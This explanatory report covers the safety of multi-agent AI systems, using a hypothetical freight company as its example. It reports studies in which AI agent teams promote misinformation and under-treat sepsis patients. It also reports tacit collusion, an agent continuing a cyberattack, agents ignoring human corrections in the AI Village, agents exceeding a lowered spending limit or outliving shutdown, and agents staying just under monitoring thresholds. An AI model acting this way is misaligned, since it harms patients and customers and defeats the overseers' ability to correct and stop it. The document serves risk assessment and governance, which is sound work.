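In one run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation saying the program should limit misinformation, but another wrote ranking code that moved articles up the list if they seemed false. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. The agents may simply have misunderstood each other, with none of them willing to spread false news. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of skill can also cause this kind of failure.

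### How much depends on the model

Shen and colleagues generated 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents each. Some were hierarchies, some sent everything through a central agent, some were flat, and some had random connections. The organization's structure made little difference, and the proportion of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered much more.

The choice of model mattered too. The table shows how far the organizations' ethics scores were below those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

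| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap between single agents and organizations in two settings. In the news task, it made both more cautious by the same amount, so the gap stayed the same.

Claude Sonnet 4's gaps were about as large as Opus 4.1's, but the two OpenAI models showed no gap. GPT-4.1 scored low for ethics both alone and in organizations, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to format their emails correctly. Since OpenAI didn't train its models on Claude's constitution, Shen and colleagues also graded those models against OpenAI's published specification and found differences in only some scenarios. The lack of a gap doesn't show that a team is safe, because the single agent may behave just as badly.

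### Which remedies worked

In a follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested remedies on five Claude models. For the software tasks, each team had a project manager and eight coders.

The sepsis program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, at an average cost of

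(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445.

A program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 people and would miss at least half the cases. Every team therefore had to give up one goal or compromise on both.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' catch rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agents'. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An assessor therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from how capable its model is, or from how the same team behaved on another task.

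The remedies had very different effects on the sepsis task.

| Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|
| A group chat | Helped somewhat with two models |
| Approval of each coder's work by a reviewer | Unreliable, even when reviewers had to consider safety |
| Making every coder responsible for the whole system's safety | Unreliable |
| Having coders report concerns to the project manager | Unreliable |
| A safety document written by the project manager | Helped modestly and inconsistently |
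| One coder as safety lead, with power to change any file | Helped with three models, uneven with two |
| Safety document and safety lead together | Brought teams to about the level of single agents |

Letting reviewers block a coder's work was not enough, and neither was instructing every coder, in another version, to fix any safety problem. Giving one agent the job of examining the finished system and the authority to change it helped more. In the news task, adding the safety document brought teams within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

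Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had a Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed that it endangered patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. In the news task, the behaviours explained only 16% of the difference, which was too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that they caused the difference.

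The remedies aim to make a team behave like a single agent, which is a good standard only if the single agent is safe. We also don't know whether they work for models from other developers. Delegation can also make a system safer. Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Delegated Misalignment* that delegating harmful requests to another agent led to more of them being carried out with four models but fewer with two, although the delegating agents were also under pressure to finish.

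### Failures that need no group agent

An organization can cause harm even if it has no goals of its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) divides failures among AI agents into three kinds. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals miss an outcome they could have reached that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate even though we want them to compete.

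To study miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on US driving conventions and another on Indian conventions. The US conventions have drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, while the Indian conventions, as they describe them, require drivers to move left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each trained model had learned a sensible rule, but the rules were incompatible.

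Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to such failures. All seven could arise at the freight company.

| Risk factor | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | The dispatcher knows that a customer rarely pays, but the quoting service doesn't |
| Network effects | The document reader turns 12 pallets into 120, and every later service uses the wrong number |
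| Selection pressures | The company keeps whichever software wins the most jobs, even if it wins them with false promises |
| Destabilising dynamics | Two carriers' quoting services react to each other's prices until both lose money |
| Commitment and trust | Two carriers could share trucks, but neither trusts the other to keep to the agreement |
| Emergent agency | The services together trap customers in expensive contracts, although none has that goal |
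| Multi-agent security | A fraudster's message passes from one service to the next |

Only emergent agency concerns goals or abilities that belong to the group. An assessor who showed that the freight company wasn't a group agent would still have to examine the other six.

Small errors can add up in an organization even when nobody has bad intentions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that one agent's false statement can become a premise for the next. Suppose a shipment passes through ten steps, each of which is right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all ten steps are right for about 90% of shipments (0.99^10). Every component could pass a test that required 99% accuracy while about one shipment in ten had an error.

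Systems can also collude without an agreement. Two carriers' quoting services might each learn that the other soon matches any price cut, and so stop cutting prices. Customers would pay more, even though the services had never exchanged a message. Economists call this tacit collusion. Hammond and colleagues include algorithmic pricing at German petrol stations among their case studies of collusion. Testing either service alone might show that it was profitable without revealing the collusion.

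Better AI won't necessarily solve these problems. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating, but warn that more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse. They classify the failures but say little about how likely each one is, and they almost entirely leave out the benefits of having many agents.

### Processes that nobody controls

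Some harmful processes may continue no matter which agents take part. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch compares them to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may take turns leading, but the group still arrives. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to stay away.

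Critch's main example is a story about companies that automate their work to keep up with competitors. They automate management first in one version and engineering first in another. Both versions end with companies that trade among themselves without people and use up resources that people need to survive. The process continues because any company that keeps slower human managers falls behind. Critch deliberately avoids calling the process an agent.

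Critics reply that these companies' AI systems must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, because an AI that served its owners well would warn them of the danger, and could compete successfully while still using the profits for people's benefit. Defenders of the story answer that the owners might tell the AI to stop consulting them because it was slowing the company down too much. Every board might want all the others to slow down, but be unable to arrange it. The stories are hypothetical, so they can't show how likely this is.

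Critch recommends both making individual agents safer and reducing the pressure on them. At the freight company, a safety lead could insist on rest breaks, but the company might then lose customers to carriers that skipped them. A law requiring breaks at every carrier removes much of that disadvantage if someone enforces it.

### When division makes a system safer

Drexler thinks dividing a system into separate services makes it safer, because the services can check one another's work, developers can limit each service's access, and people can inspect what passes between them. For instance, the freight company's document reader opens emails from strangers but can't make payments, so a fraudster who tricks it still has to get past the clerk. A unified agent that read the emails and controlled the bank account could be tricked into sending the money at once. Tomašev and colleagues partly agree,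 because they think people who deliberately build a modular AGI have a chance to add safeguards.

The experiments on AI organizations don't directly refute Drexler, because they used general models in narrow roles, and he proposed services with fixed functions. A general model may refuse to help with predatory lending if it has the whole plan, but dividing the plan weakens that protection. A program that can only calculate interest has no such judgement, so its safety depends on whoever decides how to use it and what it can access. A company that gives a general model narrow instructions could lose some of the model's judgement without getting the firm limits of a narrow program.

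Services are less useful as checks on one another when they make the same mistakes. Suppose two services each miss 10% of false invoices. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of false invoices get past both, but if the second service misses 60% of those the first one missed, 6% do. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) takes as established that agents built on the same model can fail together. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, therefore recommends using a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from a different family.

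A different model could still be too willing to agree. Anderson argues that training agents to cooperate may make them defer to one another when they should act independently. In a 2026 incident, an OpenAI agent cited its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue a cyberattack. But Anderson notes that the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat, so it isn't clear how much they influenced one another.

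Dividing permissions among components can limit harm, and the freight company can do this without also dividing information, which can hide harm. It could deny the document reader access to the bank account while letting a separate checker see the whole job, from the first email to the payment. The checker could then notice that a driver's account number had changed the day before a large invoice arrived. It would need permission to hold a payment, but not to make one. Seeing every job would also expose the checker to more private data and more misleading messages, so the company would have to protect it.

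The other services must also be unable to bypass the checker. In the consultancy experiments, agents could stop emailing a colleague who objected. At the freight company, the bank could refuse any payment that the checker hadn't approved, even if the routing program had marked it as urgent. The same arrangement could protect the drivers if the company couldn't send out a schedule until someone with authority over the whole plan had checked their hours.

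## How should a risk assessment judge a distributed system?

Suppose an insurer is deciding whether to cover the freight company and hires an assessor to judge how much harm its mix of people and software could do. Each of the methods described so far measures one part of this. The assessor could combine them in seven steps:

1. State a harm, and draw the boundary around whatever could cause or prevent it.
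2. List the components, their permissions and the models they share.
3. Test how many kinds of work the system can do, including unfamiliar ones.
4. Repeat the tests without the people, and then without each important component.
5. Block the usual route to a goal and see whether the system finds another.
6. Weight the system's decisions by their consequences.
7. Repeat the tests whenever the orchestrator changes.

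Nobody has validated this combined procedure. Researchers have tried many of the separate methods, but mostly on single models, small simulations and teams of agents. To validate it, several teams could independently assess the same 30 companies, then follow them for two years to see whether the results predicted which ones had accidents. Until someone does this, an assessor can use the procedure to look for problems but can't treat finding none as proof of safety.

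### Start with a harm

If the insurer is worried that the company will pay a fraudster, the boundary should include everything that can start, change, approve or stop a payment. That means the document reader, the messaging service, the routing program, the clerk and the bank, but the route planner can be left out. If the worry is that a tired driver will crash, the boundary should include the route planner, the manager's targets and the subcontracted drivers, and the bank isn't needed.

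The assessor can find the system's boundary by working backwards from the harm. The bank pays when it receives an instruction, the instruction comes from a queue, and the document reader fills the queue from emails. The company doesn't control the strangers who send those emails, so the assessor stops there and writes down an assumption about them, such as that some will lie.

Those strangers may also be software. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that a company can wrongly treat a system as its own when a customer or supplier has started using an agent at the other end. If the freight company's customs broker started using an agent instead of an employee to answer its emails, the freight company's messaging service would be dealing with another company's software, which could reply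 in seconds at any hour, even though the freight company had changed nothing.

### What the software can reach

For each component, the assessor lists the accounts it can use, the money it can spend, the tools it can run and the people who can change these limits. Combinations of permissions matter too. Suppose the document reader can add a new supplier to the company's records, and the routing program can pay small invoices from any supplier in the records. Together they can pay someone who wasn't in the records, which neither could do alone.

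The list should also show which components use the same model, including any that check the others. Using different models is of limited help because they often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

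### Running the tests

The breadth test covers the company's six usual kinds of work and ten unfamiliar jobs that the assessor kept secret. The assessor then repeats it without the people and without each important component. The assessor can also damage a component instead of removing it. Reid and colleagues suggest delaying responses, corrupting results or sending malformed messages, and measuring whether the rest of the system contains the fault or makes it worse.

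Testing how well the employees work without the software shows how hard it would be to switch off. In the earlier example, they could complete 57% of jobs without it, so the company might survive a month that way. If experienced staff left and the figure fell to 10%, the manager would still have the authority to stop the software, but the company might not survive without it.

Next, the assessor blocks the discounts that normally keep the trucks full and records any safety limits that the company breaks as it adapts. Suppose the trucks drop to 70% full, then recover to 84% within five weeks because the company exchanges loads with another carrier and the route planner schedules longer shifts. The recovery is evidence that the company pursues a goal, but the insurer will probably care more about the longer shifts.

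The right way to weight decisions depends on the harm being assessed. The software made 95% of the company's decisions, but those decisions accounted for only 20% of the total value. For the risk of a crash, it makes more sense to weight each decision by the hours of driving it creates. If the software writes nearly every schedule, its share by that measure could be 98%.

The assessor should also practise stopping the system. Reid and colleagues describe how agents can keep running after someone shuts down the agent that launched them. They also describe a company that cuts its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent agrees to a price above the new limit because it checked the limit only at the start. To test for both problems, the assessor could run a simulated copy of the system under a heavy workload, order a halt, lower a spending limit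 in the middle of a job, and time how long each change takes to reach every component.

The assessor has to repeat the tests whenever the orchestrator is replaced, because a new one can add abilities even if nothing else changes. New models, permissions and outside connections are also reasons to retest. The full procedure could take months, but the company could run 40 secret jobs overnight after each update. If the software normally completes 17 to 22 of them and suddenly completes 31, the company should call the assessor back. The assessor would need to replace the jobs regularly, because developers might start tailoring the software to them.

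### Why a profile is better than a score

The assessor could give the insurer a profile like this one.

| What the assessor measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Payments to new suppliers that the software can make without approval | Up to €40,000 a day |
| Usual kinds of work the software can do alone | 3 of 6 |
| Unfamiliar tasks it can master without human work | 2 of 10 |
| Jobs the employees can complete without software | 57% |
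| Response to blocked discounts | Trucks 84% full after five weeks, partly through longer shifts |
| Software's share of decisions | 95% by count, 20% by value, 98% by driving hours |
| Time needed to stop all the software | 50 minutes |

An insurer with hundreds of clients would probably prefer one number for each. Suppose the assessor rates the freight company from 0 to 10 and gives it 2 for breadth, 3 for independence, 2 for persistence and 9 for access to money. The average is 4. A consultancy that gets 5 for everything looks riskier, but a fraudster would rather attack the freight company. Giving access more weight would correct the ranking for fraud, but the same weights would be wrong for an insurer worried about people losing control of the software.

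### Different harms need different evidence

A system can be dangerous without being general. In the flash crash of 2010, US stock markets temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value, and Reid and colleagues note that investigators considered automated trading a contributor. Those programs could trade shares but couldn't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. To judge the risk of fraud at the freight company, an assessor needs the list of permissions and the results of planting false invoices, which are much more informative about that risk than the results of the ten unfamiliar tasks.

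Whether people lose the ability to direct a system depends more on whether it keeps pursuing a goal and whether anyone can stop it than on how broad its abilities are. Breadth still matters because software that can handle unfamiliar problems relies less on people. But a broad system that stops every evening until an employee restarts it is easier to direct than a narrower one that runs for years, pays for its own computing and has no clear owner.

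A distributed system's persistence can come from its shared records as well as from any one agent. Reid and colleagues describe a case from 2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. No agent needed a lasting goal of its own for the search to continue. An assessor should therefore check whether a correction reaches the shared files as well as whether agents acknowledge it.

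### When the agents belong to different organizations

Reid and colleagues divide systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum governance that all the agents share. Under singular governance, one organization controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organizations agree on common rules. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar parties, and they share no common authority.

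The freight company could operate in all three tiers in one afternoon. Its own services are under singular governance. If it booked a truck through a freight exchange, it would be under the exchange's rules. If its software searched the web for a barn and negotiated with an unknown agent, it would be in an open environment. The second case is already close to reality. HappyRobot supplies agents that negotiate rates with carriers for freight operators including DHL and Ryder, although most of the carriers still use people to negotiate.

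The company can do less by itself with each tier. In the first tier, it can read all the logs and stop every agent. On an exchange, its own records might show an agreed price of €900 while the carrier's show €1,100, with no reliable way to match the two sets. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared system for identifying agents and a log that nobody can secretly alter, in which each company signs the record of what its agents did. The signature makes the company answerable for the record, though it doesn't prove that the record is true.

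Testing also gets harder. Members of an exchange could test their agents together in a simulated market. If they refuse, the freight company can only build imitations of the other agents, and its results will depend on how closely the imitations match the real agents. In an open environment, the company doesn't know which agents to imitate, so Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as a possible attacker.

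The most serious problem that Reid and colleagues raise for risk assessment applies even within one company. Conventional risk management requires a list of everything a system will do before anyone approves it, but the possible activities of a general-purpose agent are "by construction, not enumerable". Many companies deal with this by restricting the agent until they can list its activities, which also removes much of its usefulness. Reid and colleagues also raise the possibility that a company could approve each of the agent's plans instead of the agent itself, or treat the agent like an apprentice and give it more freedom as evidence builds up. Unlike an apprentice, however, the agent can't be answerable for its mistakes, so someone else would have to be.

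It makes sense to begin with permissions because the assessor can't list every use that the freight company's software might make of a bank account, but can find out how much money is in it. Even a list of permissions can go out of date during a job if agents are free to connect to new tools, which other agents may have written. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools to agents. The share of those servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% to 62% in about a year. A company that wants its assessment to stay current should therefore require approval for new connections.

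The framework describes what could go wrong and who could act, but it doesn't estimate how likely each failure is. Much of what it covers in open environments hasn't yet happened on a large scale. Its account of current practice comes from conversations with a selection of companies in mid-2026, few of which were deliberately connecting agents from different parts of their business.

### Signs of a patchwork

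General capability could emerge across a network without any single company noticing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Because this capability could emerge gradually, they would track how quickly a network's abilities grow as well as whether those abilities pass a threshold.

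They propose three more specific warning signs, which they consider especially important in combination. The first is a sudden jump in the problems a group of agents can solve. The second is that the group accumulates resources, such as computing power. The third is the appearance of an "intelligence core", a stable group of agents that exchange large amounts of information.

Suppose the freight company's software can reach 200 agents at other companies and on the exchange. Of the 19,900 possible pairs of these agents, only 600 (3%) exchange messages in a typical week. Among six of the agents, however, 14 of the 15 possible pairs (93%) exchange messages every day. That group is worth examining, but it could easily be harmless, because a payroll program and an accounting program also exchange messages every day. The group would be more worrying if it had recently started solving customs disputes,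 writing software and hiring other agents, and if its spending on computing had tripled.

Such a group may also be hard to follow over time, because people and software can delete agents, copy them or restart them under new names. If copies with new names replaced all six agents, an investigator who tracked names might wrongly think the group had broken up. Tracking the jobs the agents do would be more reliable.

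Tomašev and colleagues propose connecting some of these signs to automatic responses. If a group took over too much computing power, created new agents too quickly or suddenly did much better on standard tests, the system could isolate it and limit its resources. They don't specify the thresholds, and nobody has shown that the signs can predict general capability. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* adds that monitoring needs to avoid penalizing companies that follow the rules.

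### False alarms, missing records and gaming

Monitoring for rare events produces many false alarms. Suppose a regulator monitors 10,000 networks, ten of which are becoming general. A warning sign that appears in 90% of those ten and 2% of the rest would correctly flag nine networks and wrongly flag about 200, so only about 4% of the alarms would be real.

The regulator could wait until two such signs appear. If they were independent in both groups, it would get about eight real alarms and four false ones. But the signs probably aren't independent, because a busy December could increase both spending and message traffic. If half the networks that falsely showed one sign also showed the other, about 100 false alarms would remain.

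The regulator also couldn't calculate these rates today. Reid and colleagues report that data on agent failures are scarce and that public databases mostly contain dramatic cases. Companies rarely publish the smaller failures they catch themselves, although these could be the most useful for prevention.

Even basic counts can be unreliable, because a network that seems to have thousands of independent members may have only a few owners. Researchers who studied the agent platform Moltbook could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

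When records are missing, the assessor should report a range. Suppose the freight company makes decisions worth €500,000 a week but has records for only €350,000, of which the software decided €70,000. The software's share is 14% if people made all the unrecorded decisions and 44% if the software made them all. Reporting only its 20% share of the recorded decisions would hide this uncertainty.

Measurements can also stop working once people or software adapt to them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by spacing out transactions that would otherwise trigger a halt. They recommend changing the measures and keeping the exact triggers secret, as financial auditors do. But a company can't easily correct or challenge a finding if it doesn't know the rule. As a compromise, the assessor could announce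 that it will test payments without revealing which invoices are false.

### Rules for models

Laws can attach duties to a model, a deployed system or a company. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives the case for deciding which models to regulate by how much computation was used to train them. For a given type of model, more training computation usually means greater capability. Regulators can measure this computation fairly easily, and a high threshold exempts small developers because the largest models cost so much to train.

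This works less well if developers find other ways to improve their models. Caputo (2025) argued that progress through ever larger initial training runs seemed to be ending, which would undermine rules that assumed it would continue. Distributed systems add another difficulty because the freight company could gain new abilities from a better orchestrator without anyone training a larger model.

### Rules for systems and the EU AI Act

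The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities and AI systems by the risks they pose, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026. The case for regulating systems is that the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists tools for managing workers as a high-risk use. If the freight company's route planner also assigned shifts to drivers, it might face strict rules that wouldn't apply to the messaging service, even if both used the same model.

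Many of these rules are not yet in force. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament briefing, they will now apply from December 2027 to high-risk uses such as managing workers, and from August 2028 to AI built into products that the EU already regulates. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards that companies will need.

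The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's official guidance, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, as quoted in Netskope's *Agents and the EU Act*, the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are enough to cover them. The guidance adds that "agentic AI" sometimes refers to a combination of several agents, but that the relationship between the terms "AI agents" and "agentic AI" is still evolving. This seems to leave open whether the freight company's four services and routing program are one system or five. In April, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also said that the Act covers agents, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, reported that officials were still assessing the new risks.

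The freight company can't rely on its model's developer to comply for it. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* explains that a company that builds an agent and puts it into service under its own name may be the agent's provider, with its own duties. If it only uses an agent that someone else provides, it is normally a deployer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that other laws also apply, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability.

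Rules based on use depend on knowing what a system is for. That is easy with a program that assigns shifts, but much harder with an agent whose activities nobody can list in advance. Such rules also require someone to be responsible for the system, and a system that formed from parts at several companies might have no provider for the whole.

### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers instead of particular models or uses. Duties on a company can cover models that it uses only internally, and teams of agents that it builds from models it has already tested. They can also make it easier to decide who pays for harm. Tomašev and colleagues point out that corporate law already holds a firm liable as a single entity, without requiring a court to trace the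 harm to one employee.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models already include some duties of this kind, and developers can use a code of practice to help them comply. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires developers to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. Developers must describe these roles in their safety frameworks and give the people who hold these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power.

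Regulators are also watching what happens inside AI companies. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes incidents at AI laboratories as the first enforcement test for the EU's rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. At a meeting in November, the EU's AI Office also presented a review of technological developments that included the automation of AI research.

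According to ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, three US states had passed laws on developers' safety frameworks by August 2026. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It also says each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. A published framework is therefore limited evidence of what a developer will do.

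An assessor who reads a developer's safety case should check whether its tests apply before employees start using a model or only before the public does, and whether the developer tested the model alone or in the teams that its employees run. The wording can leave both unclear. For example, Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming covered "internal deployment", but its reviewers had to infer who the users would be and couldn't tell whether "AI model" included memory and tools.

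Rules for large developers would miss the freight company, which is small and doesn't train models, even though its software can pay out €40,000 a day. Extending the rules to every company that uses AI would be expensive, and could burden a bakery with a chatbot as much as the freight company. A law could instead set the threshold by what a company's software can do without approval, such as how much money it can move.

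None of the three kinds of rule fits a network of separate companies very well. The operator of a freight exchange could take on some of the duties, such as requiring members to test their agents together, keeping the shared log, and pausing trading if too many agents started acting the same way. But if the freight company's software finds a barn through an unknown agent on the open web, there is no operator to do this. As Reid and colleagues note, nobody there can see the whole network, and it isn't clear who would have the legal right to stop it.
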